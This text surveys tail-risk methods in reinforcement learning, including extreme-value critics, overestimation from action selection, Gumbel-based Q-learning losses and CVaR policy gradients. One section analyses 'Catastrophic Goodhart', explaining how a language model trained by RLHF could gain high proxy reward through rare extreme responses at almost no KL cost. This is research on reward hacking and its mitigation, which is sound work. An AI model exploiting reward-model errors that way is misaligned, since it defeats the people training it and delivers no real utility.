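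To get more data for the fit, EVO reuses costs from earlier policies, but the published formula distorts the tail. It multiplies each old cost by the new policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the old policy's. If the new policy takes an action three times as often, a cost of 20 enters the fit as 60, which may be higher than any cost that can occur. The standard method would count the cost of 20 three times. Both give the same mean, but the published version changes the quantiles.

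Gao and colleagues trained EVO and competing methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with six random seeds and 10 million steps each. They report that EVO reached the safe region quickly and then had no violations. The learning curves plot average costs, so this means the average stayed below the limit of 25, though individual episodes may have exceeded it. They also divided each method's average return by its violation rate plus a small constant. EVO had the highest ratio on seven tasks and was a close second on the eighth.

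They then tested EVO without some of its parts. With a constant quantile constraint instead of the fitted one, the policy still met the limit but earned less reward. Performance also fell when they removed EVO's replay rule, which retrains more often on samples with extreme rewards or costs.

These results support EVO as a training method more than they support its model of the tail. On one task, a fit to only ten samples was enough to meet the limit. With ten excesses and a true shape of 1/3, the standard error of ξ is about 0.4, so the fitted shape is mostly noise. The policy probably benefited from having any margin at all, rather than an accurate one. In the speed-limit tasks, each violation adds exactly 1 to the cost and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so the costs are bounded. Fitting took less than ten seconds of a training run of nearly 12 hours.

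### Where a lower variance can come from

EVAC and EVO both come with a theorem that the GPD makes estimates of extreme quantiles less noisy. Take EVAC's threshold at the 96% quantile and suppose the critic needs the 99% quantile. Since 3 of the top 4 percentage points lie below it, this is the 75% quantile of the excess. With h for the density of the excess at that point, the usual formula for n samples gives these variances:

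direct estimate from n costs: 0.99 × 0.01 / (n × 0.04² × h²) = 6.19 / (n h²)

estimate from n excesses: 0.75 × 0.25 / (n h²) = 0.19 / (n h²)

The second variance is 33 times smaller, which is the advantage both theorems describe. But the comparison uses the same n for costs and for excesses, and only 4% of costs exceed the threshold, so n costs give about 0.04n excesses. With that many excesses, the second variance rises to 4.69/(n h²), and the advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.3.

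Even that factor depends on knowing the true 96% quantile in advance. If the program estimates this quantile from the same costs, its result is the sample's 96% quantile plus the 75% quantile of the sample's excesses over it. That sum is the sample's 99% quantile, so the advantage disappears. The proof for EVO has the same flaw.

Any real gain must come from fitting a curve to all the excesses, which the theorems don't analyse. In the worked example, the fit reduced the standard error of the CVaR from 26 to 18. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the shape parameter ξ, and if ξ were known, the standard error would fall to about 6. Estimating one ξ from many similar states could therefore help more than fitting each state separately, if their tails are similar.

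Fitting the tail introduces bias, which can be large when the worst outcomes have a different cause from the moderately bad ones. Suppose the costs in the worked example come from ordinary wear, and the machine also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode of a fire that costs 1,000. The true CVaR at 0.1% is then about 150. Four times out of five, a sample of 2,000 episodes contains no fire, and the fit to that sample still gives 55.

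## Errors made by picking the action that looks best

An agent estimates the costs of many actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. This choice favours actions whose estimates are too low by chance. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen action tends to be too low.

Suppose 100 actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimation errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 30. The lowest of the 100 estimates then averages about −65. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore incurs a cost of 10, although the critic predicted a gain of about 65 on average. Most papers use rewards instead of costs, so they call this effect overestimation.

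### How the tail sets the size of the effect

The table shows the average of the largest of n independent errors, in standard deviations. Both distributions have the same variance.

| Number of actions | Gaussian errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 17 |

With only a few actions, the lowest estimate understates the true cost slightly less under Student-t errors than under Gaussian errors of the same variance, because most Student-t errors are smaller. With many actions, the lowest estimate usually comes from an extreme error, and these are larger under the Student-t's heavy tail. The average underestimate grows roughly with the square root of log n for Gaussian errors and with the cube root of n for Student-t errors, where n is the number of actions. With 10,000 actions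 that all cost 10, the lowest estimate averages −106 for Gaussian errors and about −510 for Student-t errors.

These figures are for equally good actions with independent errors. If one action is far better than the rest, the agent usually picks it and luck matters little. An error shared by all the estimates also does no harm here, because it shifts them all equally. If the correlation between any two Gaussian errors is 0.9, the figure for 100 actions falls from 2.5 to 0.8.

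The chosen action also looks safer than it is. Suppose each of 100 actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, and the agent has tried each of them 100 times. About 90 of them will have shown no cost, so the agent estimates both their mean cost and their CVaR at zero. It will prefer any of them to an action that always costs 0.5, although their true mean cost is 1.

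Picking the action that looks best causes larger errors in tail measures than in the mean because tail measures are harder to estimate. With 1,000 observed costs from action A, the standard error is 0.95 for the mean and about 4.4 for CVaR at α = 1%. If the agent picks the lowest of 100 such estimates, that estimate is about 2.4 too low for the mean and about 11 too low for CVaR.

Bootstrapping then passes the error on. In Q-learning, the target uses the lowest estimate at the next state, so it is too low on average even if the individual errors have mean zero. If every state has ten equally good actions and each round of updates adds fresh Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the values settle about 152 too low at γ = 0.99.

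### The Gumbel error model

Selection also changes the shape of the errors. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, start from a classical theorem about the largest of n independent draws. For a Gaussian and many other light-tailed distributions, the suitably rescaled maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution as n grows. The Gumbel has the density

f(x) = (1/β) exp(−z − e⁻ᶻ), where z = (x − μ)/β

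with location μ and scale β. Its long tail is on the high side. The smallest of many estimated costs follows the mirror image, with a long tail on the low side.

If the estimates for several actions have independent Gumbel errors of the same scale, the highest estimate also has a Gumbel error of that scale. So once repeated selection has produced Gumbel errors, further selection preserves their shape. Garg and colleagues conclude that squared error, which corresponds to Gaussian errors, is the wrong loss for Q-learning.

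Despite the name "extreme", this model does not suit heavy-tailed errors. The Gumbel's long tail falls off exponentially, and its excess kurtosis is 2.4. If the original errors have a power-law tail, as a Student-t does, the rescaled maximum instead approaches a Fréchet distribution with the same tail index. A footnote in the paper wrongly extends the argument to all bounded errors. The limit for the maximum of uniform errors is neither Gumbel nor Fréchet.

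To check the model, Garg and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic for 100,000 steps and logged its TD errors every 5,000 steps. On simulated cheetah and walker robots, the errors were skewed and a Gumbel fitted them better than a Gaussian. The fit was worse on a hopper. These results are reasonable evidence of skew but not of how the far tail behaves, because the program clipped the errors to the plotted range before fitting. The plots also show TD errors pooled over many states, not the estimation errors that the derivation is about.

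### What the Gumbel loss learns

The regression loss comes from the likelihood of Gumbel noise. For costs, with target x and estimate h, it is

loss = exp((h − x)/β) − (h − x)/β − 1

and the estimate that minimises its average is

h = −β log E[exp(−x/β)]

This is a soft minimum, which approaches the lowest possible target as β shrinks and the mean target as β grows. The critic can therefore learn the value of a nearly optimal action from the actions in a dataset, without searching over actions outside it.

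The loss doesn't correct the optimism described above. Garg and colleagues prove that noise in the action values makes the soft optimum too favourable on average. The loss is also the likelihood of noise with a long tail towards high costs, even though the selection argument gives errors with a long tail towards low costs.

How the loss treats risk depends heavily on what it averages over. The formula for h is the entropic measure with a negative risk parameter, so it is risk-seeking when x is a random cost. For action B, whose mean is 10, it gives about 1 at β = 10. Garg and colleagues avoid this in their main algorithm by using the Gumbel loss only across actions and squared error across random outcomes. Their variant of TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, applies the Gumbel loss directly to the targets, which is sound only if the environment has no randomness.

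The exponential makes training unstable. With β = 1, an estimate 10 above its target produces a gradient of about 22,000, compared with 10 for half the squared error. The program clips large errors and rescales each batch, but about one run in six on the hopper and a four-legged robot still became unstable, and Garg and colleagues restarted those runs.

Their method did very well on several offline benchmarks, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, and moderately well when the agent could collect its own data. But Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* that the offline evaluation used the best score during training instead of the final one. On one medium-sized maze, the original paper reports 67.8 with common settings, while Omura and colleagues quote a final score of 0. Reporting the best of many noisy scores is the same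 mistake as trusting the lowest of many estimated costs.

### Logistic, symmetrised and fading errors

The Gumbel argument depends on the errors being independent, but one network usually produces the estimates for all states and actions. In their earlier work on Symmetric Q-learning, Omura and colleagues object that this dependence breaks the theorem's assumptions. They found that the errors were skewed to the left on two simulated robot tasks and to the right on others. On a third robot, the shape of the error distribution also changed during training.

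The distribution of the noise added to the targets is a mirror image of the error distribution. The sum of an error and an independent mirrored copy is symmetric, so the skew disappears. But the variance doubles, any power-law tail remains, and the expected target is still too high by the same amount.

The symmetric method beat an adaptation of Extreme Q-learning by a wide margin. On a simulated humanoid, its final return was 5,252, compared with 82 for the adaptation and 4,606 for the unmodified algorithm. Part of the gain over the unmodified algorithm may come from using 20 critics instead of 10, since that algorithm also improved on the humanoid with 20.

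*LLQL* derives a logistic distribution instead. If the target and the estimate are independent Gumbel variables of the same scale, the TD error between them is logistic. The derivation assumes a finite number of actions, deterministic transitions, independent initial errors and a discount factor close to 1. The logistic had the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in all 17 tasks, though the gap was still 0.27 on one humanoid task. The Gaussian fit better than the Gumbel in 13 of them.

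The logistic's tails also fall off exponentially, and its loss limits the influence of large errors. With the scale of 10 that *LLQL* uses in most of its online tasks, minimizing this loss gives an estimated mean cost of 2.2 for action B instead of 10. The logistic and the generalized Gaussian of Kim and colleagues are both symmetric, so neither can represent the skew that selection produces.

The Maclaurin method keeps the Gumbel loss but replaces the exponential with the first terms of its series. For costs, with z = (h − x)/β, the loss is

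z²/2! + z³/3! + … + zⁿ/n!

where n is even. At n = 2 this is the squared-error loss, and as n grows it approaches the Gumbel loss. For an error of z = 10, the gradient is 10 at n = 2, 227 at n = 4 and about 4,850 at n = 8.

Omura and colleagues averaged returns over five simulated robot tasks. At β = 0.1, Extreme Q-learning scored 39 and their method with n = 8 scored 648. At β = 5, the scores were 639 and 675. Their method therefore mainly makes small values of β usable. It would not help with errors like those of action C, because the gradient at n = 4 contains the cube of the error, whose average is already infinite for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.

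Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Q-Learning*, report that the Maclaurin version can still be unstable and that both versions need a new β for each dataset. They estimate β for each state from the gap between two quantiles of the action values. The designer no longer has to tune β, but the conversion from gap to β still assumes a Gumbel shape.

Even under the original theory, Gumbel errors shrink over time. Garg and colleagues show that with deterministic transitions, each update multiplies the scale of an existing Gumbel error by γ. At γ = 0.99, the scale halves after 69 updates. New approximation errors keep entering, so the shape of the error distribution depends on the balance between old and new errors. With random transitions, the critic also averages over next states, and Garg and colleagues expect a mixture of Gumbel and Gaussian errors. A fixed error model is therefore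 a poor basis for estimating risk, even if training with its loss works well.

### Using a second critic

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) separates choosing an action from evaluating it. One critic picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and a second critic estimates that action's cost. If their errors are independent, the second critic's error is unrelated to the choice. In the example of 100 actions that all cost 10, the first critic's lowest estimate averages −65, but the second critic's estimate for that action averages 10.

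Choosing the action with one critic and valuing it with a second works for any tail shape, as long as the errors have mean zero. The resulting value can still somewhat underestimate the best available action, because the first critic sometimes picks a worse one. The second critic gives a fairer value for that choice but doesn't prevent it.

Many actor-critic algorithms, including TD3, train two critics to be more cautious and use the worse of the two estimates, which for costs is the higher one. For a single action with Gaussian errors, this raises the estimate by 0.56 standard deviations on average. An extreme underestimate remains only if both critics make it, so its probability is squared. With 10,000 actions, the average optimism falls from 17 standard deviations to about 3 for Student-t errors, and from 3.9 to 2.4 for Gaussian errors.

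The large improvement for heavy tails requires independent critics, which are hard to get in practice because both critics usually train on the same stored transitions. If those transitions don't include a disaster that an action can cause, both critics will miss it, and even the more pessimistic estimate will be too low.

REDQ, the algorithm that Omura and colleagues modified for Symmetric Q-learning, trains ten critics and computes each target using the lower estimate from two chosen at random. Without this step, overestimation would build up quickly because REDQ makes 20 updates for every step in the environment.

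### What a margin of k standard deviations assumes

A designer can also use an ensemble of critics to add an explicit margin. The cautious estimate is the critics' mean minus k standard deviations for rewards, or plus k standard deviations for costs. How well this protects depends on the tail of the errors. The table shows the chance that the true cost exceeds the cautious estimate for a single action, assuming that the ensemble's mean error is zero and its standard deviation equals the error's true standard deviation.

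| k | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Any distribution, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | 3.8% |

At k = 2, the margin protects almost equally well against Gaussian and Student-t errors, so a designer who checks only moderate errors will not notice a problem. But an agent that searches over many actions needs the margin to cover the errors in nearly all of them. For a 95% chance of covering all of 10,000 independent errors, k must be 4.4 if the errors are Gaussian and about 35 if they are Student-t.

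A margin that large would make almost every action look terrible, so more data or a smaller set of actions is usually a better remedy than a larger k.

The ensemble's standard deviation is also only an estimate. It measures how much the critics' value estimates differ, so it can be small when they all leave out the same danger. In the example with 90 clean records, an ensemble trained on the same data could have a standard deviation near zero for all 90 actions, and then no value of k would help.

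### Catastrophic Goodhart

The error can also be in the reward itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a language model then learns to produce responses that it scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it as

U = V + X

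where U is the proxy reward, V the true utility and X the error. Higher is better for all three. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A simple version of the problem is to draw n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the average true utility of the chosen response.

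| Responses compared | Gaussian error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

With Gaussian errors, searching over more responses keeps finding better ones. With Student-t errors, utility first rises and then falls back towards the average, because beyond a certain size the search mostly finds responses with extreme errors. The selected response's proxy reward still keeps rising, reaching about 17.5 for 10,000 responses.

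Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for selection by a threshold. They assume that V and X are independent and V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, the average utility of responses with U above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the tail of X instead falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average utility grows without limit.

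### Why a KL penalty does not stop it

RLHF usually limits how far the model may move from its starting point, the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the log of how much more likely the new model makes them. Training maximises

E[U] − λ × KL divergence

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability, multiplied by eᵗˣ, goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. The Student-t qualifies, while the Gaussian, the Gumbel and the logistic do not.

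Their central theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of responses with a reward above t to a value proportional to 1/t. As t grows, these responses become rarer, but their rewards are large enough to keep the average high. The KL penalty shrinks because the new model almost always behaves like the base model.

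If a proxy reward follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the policy can raise the mean reward by 10 by producing rewards above 1,000 in 0.67% of responses, at a KL divergence of 0.11. It can achieve the same increase at a KL divergence of 0.0002 by producing rewards above a million in one response out of 150,000. For a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation, raising the mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

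If the extreme rewards come from error and utility is light-tailed, such a policy's average utility hardly differs from the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that their result carries over from reward distributions to actual language-model policies, because the text so far determines the model's state and the reward depends only on the finished text.

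The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a fixed penalty more often increases both the reward and the KL divergence, which may still improve utility. They are more worried about a cap on the KL divergence. A model that has reached the cap can gain more proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

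### The independence condition

Kwa and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(U/λ), which is the product of exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ). If V and X are independent, the policy shifts V exactly as it would if the reward had no error. For a standard Gaussian V, the average utility becomes 1/λ. If U is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(U/λ) is infinite, so no optimal policy exists, just as the entropic measure is infinite for action C.

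The theorem as printed does not state that the error must be independent of the utility V, although the discussion says this is required. The theorem fails without this assumption. For example, if the error is −2V, then the proxy U equals −V, and optimising U makes V as low as possible.

The weaker condition that the proxy is right on average for every value of the utility V isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard Gaussian and the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. Only mediocre responses, those with V in that range, can have large errors, so almost all responses with very high proxy rewards are mediocre, and their average utility falls back toward zero.

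### Testing reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The Llama test is more relevant because a real base model produces sensible text. Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly Gaussian, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were Gaussian.

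They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores especially highly. The best one they found was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. For a Gaussian reward, a policy with the same KL divergence that chose only the highest-scoring responses would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

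These results are fair evidence that the two models had no heavy tail that the search could find. But 16,000 samples contain little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The tests also measure U instead of the error. A light-tailed U makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but does not rule it out, because heavy tails in V and X could cancel.

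Even so, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard can lower the score given by a better reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens both in reinforcement learning and when a program picks the best of n responses. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are dependent, though they mention that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails. A light-tailed reward model is therefore not enough to prevent this failure.

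### Bounded rewards and a stronger penalty

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart because no rare response can have an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can create a new error when the true utility is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits gets the same reward for every loss past the clipping limit, so it has no incentive to make its largest losses smaller unless it can bring them back within the limit.

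Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2 it is

log E[(new probability / old probability)²]

with the average taken over the base model's responses. In the Student-t example, the policy with rewards above 1,000 has a Rényi divergence of 12, and the one with rewards above a million has 19. The rarer and more extreme hack now has the higher penalty, whereas its KL divergence was close to zero.

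At order 2, the protection requires only that the reward have finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence D can raise the mean reward by at most √(eᴰ − 1) standard deviations, or about 1.3 when D = 1. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for tails that fall off at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for a constant K. When θ is below 1, this family includes many heavy-tailed distributions, but no power laws.

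For such tails, the average maximum of n rewards grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 responses doubles log n, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.4 for Gaussian-like tails (θ = 2) and 4 for θ = ½.

In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model's input, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than the KL penalty did. With the Rényi penalties, the proxy reward also agreed better with a more reliable reward. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, but that paper found scores consistent with light tails. Zhang's experiments show that the penalty helps when heavy tails are present, but they don't measure how often such tails occur. The theorems bound only the proxy reward, so they do not guarantee that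 utility improves when the proxy's errors depend on utility.

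## Making the policy avoid tail risk

A tail estimate makes an agent safer only if it changes the agent's actions. It can change them through a penalty on each action, a limit on the cost, or the gradient of the CVaR of whole episodes. Each method can fail even when the critic models the tail well.

### A penalty on each action

When rewards and costs are separate signals, the actor can choose actions that minimise

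−R(s, a) + λ × CVaR(s, a)

R is the expected return from rewards, CVaR is the critic's estimate for the cost return, and λ is how much expected return the agent will give up to lower the CVaR by 1. Suppose one action has an R of 12 and a CVaR of 40, and another has an R of 10 and a CVaR of 15. The agent prefers the first action if λ is below 0.08 and the second if λ is higher.

The actor can learn from every stored transition this way, and the penalty can be selective, so a robot can slow down near a hazard and drive fast elsewhere. But the penalty is only as accurate as the critic, and it covers only future costs, so it doesn't minimise the CVaR of the whole episode. The right λ depends on the units of reward and cost. Tetteh and Fleming used values from 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation tasks and from 20 to 30 for running robots, whose rewards are about a hundred times larger.

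### A limit with an adjustable multiplier

A designer usually knows the acceptable cost better than the right λ. With d for the limit and η for the step size, the program can adjust λ, now called a multiplier, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR − d))

The multiplier rises while the CVaR is above the limit and falls while it is below. WCSAC updates the multiplier using the critic's estimate of the CVaR, so if the critic is too optimistic, the penalty shrinks even while the real costs exceed the limit. This happened on the harder robot tasks. Keswani and colleagues avoid this by updating the multiplier from the actual costs of recent episodes and using the critic's CVaR only for the penalty on actions.

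Recent episodes give a noisy estimate of CVaR. Suppose a tenth of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR at α = 10% is 100. An estimate from the last ten episodes is the highest of their ten costs, which is 100 about 65% of the time and 0 otherwise.

A limit on the mean cost is easier to enforce than a limit on the tail, but it constrains the tail only loosely. If costs can't be negative, the worst tenth of outcomes can average up to ten times the mean, so a mean of 25 allows a worst tenth that averages 250. Keeping the mean at or below 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth averages no more than 25. A strict limit on the mean can therefore control the tail without a model of the tail, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

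### The gradient of CVaR

A policy gradient can instead use the costs of complete episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard estimate for CVaR. For N episodes with costs G₁ to G_N, it is

gradient = 1/(αN) × the sum, over episodes with Gᵢ > b, of (Gᵢ − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here b is the batch's VaR, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the policy's probability of the action it took at step t. The program moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. The program can treat b as fixed because CVaR is a minimum over possible thresholds b, so a small change in b at the minimizing value has no effect on CVaR.

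For example, suppose the three highest costs in a batch of ten episodes are 20, 50 and 90, and α is 30%. Then b is 20, those three episodes get weights of 0, 10 and 23.3, and the other seven have no influence.

This method needs no critic and directly targets the CVaR of the episode. The best policy may still depend on the costs so far. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) adds these costs to the state and alternates between improving the policy for a given b and improving b. Its theory assumes bounded costs, which excludes action C.

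The main drawback is that the gradient discards most of the data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size at αN, so 400 episodes count as 20 at α = 5%. According to *BCPPO* (2026), the noise can grow in proportion to 1/α.

### When the worst episodes all cost the same

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate a more serious failure in a maze with a short and a long path to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 16, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path charges a random fee, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The fee averages 6.4 across all episodes, so the short path is better on average. In the worst 5% of episodes the fee averages 76, so the long path has the better CVaR at that level.

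With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent never learned to take the long path. At times it took this path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these were good episodes, so none was in the worst 5%. In most updates, all the worst episodes ended before the agent reached either the guard or the goal. Each had a total penalty of exactly 32, so Gᵢ − b was zero for all of them and the policy didn't change. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

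Small improvements don't change the CVaR itself here, so the problem is more than an inaccurate gradient. For action B, the CVaR at α = 5% is 100, and it would still be 100 if the agent lowered the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to 9%.

Larger batches don't help. If a share β of episodes has the same worst cost, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

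With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 episodes per batch, the agent's chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million, and larger batches lower it further. The proof assumes that the policy stays fixed when the gradient is zero, so adding an exploration bonus could still let the agent escape.

This failure is easy to detect because the worst episodes have identical costs, the gradient is close to zero, and the batches contain successful episodes that are never used in an update. It is still a problem, and *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) lists it among four structural difficulties of risk-sensitive learning.

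### Sampling more bad conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad decisions. It starts training at a risk level of 100%, which means optimizing the ordinary average, and lowers the level steadily to the target α over the first 80% of training, so the agent learns from successful episodes early on. Meanwhile, a sampler changes the simulator's settings, such as how often the guard appears, to produce more of the conditions that lead to low returns.

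To correct for sampling bad conditions more often, the program weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability. It limits these weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler makes a condition twenty times as common, its episodes should have a weight of 1/20 but get 1/5. They therefore count four times as much as they should, which makes the agent more cautious than the target α implies. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original settings, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

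In the maze, the agent needed both the gradual risk level and the sampler. With only the gradual risk level, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from successful episodes. In a driving game, the agent had to follow a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost at α = 1% was 28% lower than the baselines', and an agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient did worse than one that ignored risk.

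This is good evidence that rare conditions are worth oversampling. But the designer has to control the conditions and know which settings to vary. If the simulator has no setting for a particular danger, the sampler can't make it more common.

### Capping the returns of good episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes but stops rewarding improvements beyond a threshold. In terms of costs, it replaces each episode's cost G with the larger of G and the threshold b, and minimises the average.

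The program penalizes each step by the change in this total. Without discounting, this is the same penalty Muni and colleagues use in their table-based method.

If b is the VaR of the policy with the lowest CVaR, minimising this average finds that policy. For any policy, the average is at least α × CVaR + (1 − α) × b, because the worst fraction α of episodes contribute at least their own costs and the rest contribute at least b each. The policy with the lowest CVaR attains this bound exactly, so no other policy has a lower average.

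In practice the best policy's VaR is unknown, so the program gradually moves b towards the VaR of recent batches. It also keeps b below the cost of doing nothing. In a harder version of the maze, where an agent that never reaches the goal has a cost of 161, the maximum for b was 151. A successful episode then counts as 151 instead of 161, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

In that maze, all six training runs with return capping found the long path at α = 5%. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found it in two of six runs when trained only on the worst episodes, and the standard CVaR gradient did not find it in any run. In a route-planning task, return capping and this version of PPO performed about equally, but only with two failed PPO runs out of eight excluded, as in Mead and colleagues' main plot.

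The results depended heavily on the maximum chosen for b. In both mazes, the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path before it discovered the long one. The proof describes the best policy but doesn't cover how easily training finds it. A moon-landing task needed a different maximum, and setting it required training a risk-neutral agent first.

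### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. They write the objective as

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × the average quantile in the worst fraction α

Both parts have the same value, so the weight ω doesn't change the goal. But a quantile critic can learn from every transition, and it provides a gradient for the second part even when the standard CVaR gradient is zero.

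For each episode, the program picks a random tail level, such as 4%, and finds the cost that 4% of episodes exceed. After each step, it subtracts the observed cost from that amount and finds the probability that costs from the next state onward will exceed the remainder. An action gets a positive score if it lowers this probability. For example, lowering it from 4% to 3% scores 0.01.

Luo and Delage tested the method on a maze at α = 10%, and on a moon lander and a balancing task at α = 20%, with ten training runs each. The method reliably learned the long path in the maze, and on the moon lander it was the only method whose policies nearly always landed on the side without random rewards. Return capping earned high returns but did not produce the safer behaviour in every run.

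The comparison with return capping may be unfair, because Luo and Delage appear to have used the theoretically correct threshold in the maze, and that choice worked worst for Mead and colleagues. Each update also used only 20 episodes, so at α = 10% the standard CVaR gradient was computed from at most two of them. All the added noise was Gaussian, so these tests measure how well the methods learn from few episodes, not how well they handle heavy tails. It is not yet known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but the program can reduce ω to zero late in training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

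### When caution comes too early

An agent with a critic can also get stuck because the critic overestimates the cost of a safe route early in training, when it has little data on that route. A cautious agent then avoids the route and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with WCSAC in another version of the maze. The short path cost 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long path always cost 4, and the limit was 5. If the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, the short path had a mean cost of 4.7, within the limit, but the worst 5% of episodes cost 20. An agent that limited only the mean always took the short path.

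WCSAC found the long path in six of ten runs when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, and in three of ten when it appeared in 10%. In the illustrated failure, the agent took neither path. An agent can therefore meet its cost limit by doing nothing, so a low cost is a good sign only if the agent also completes its task.

McCarthy and colleagues' remedy, ORAC, uses a separate policy to collect data. It trains several critics and explores using optimistic estimates of reward and cost. For rewards, it adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their mean, and for each quantile of the cost, it subtracts a multiple from the mean. Actions look better when the critics disagree about them, so the agent tries them, but the estimated cost stays high for actions the critics agree are dangerous. ORAC trains the final policy without this optimism.

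ORAC found the long path in 18 of 20 runs (ten of ten in one set and eight of ten in the other), compared with 9 of 20 for WCSAC. On harder robot tasks the benefit was small, and most differences were within the variation between runs. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training, because it deliberately tries actions whose risk is uncertain. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that a single mistake could destroy.

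### When the multiplier oscillates

An adjustable multiplier can make the agent alternate between taking too much risk and being too cautious. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost falls far below the limit. The multiplier shrinks until the cost rises back to the limit, by which point the penalty is too weak.

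Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier depends only on the sum of past violations, so it lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Their remedy adds terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is rising. With J for the measured cost, it is

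λ = max(0, K₁(J − d) + K₂ × the sum of past violations + K₃ × the latest rise in J)

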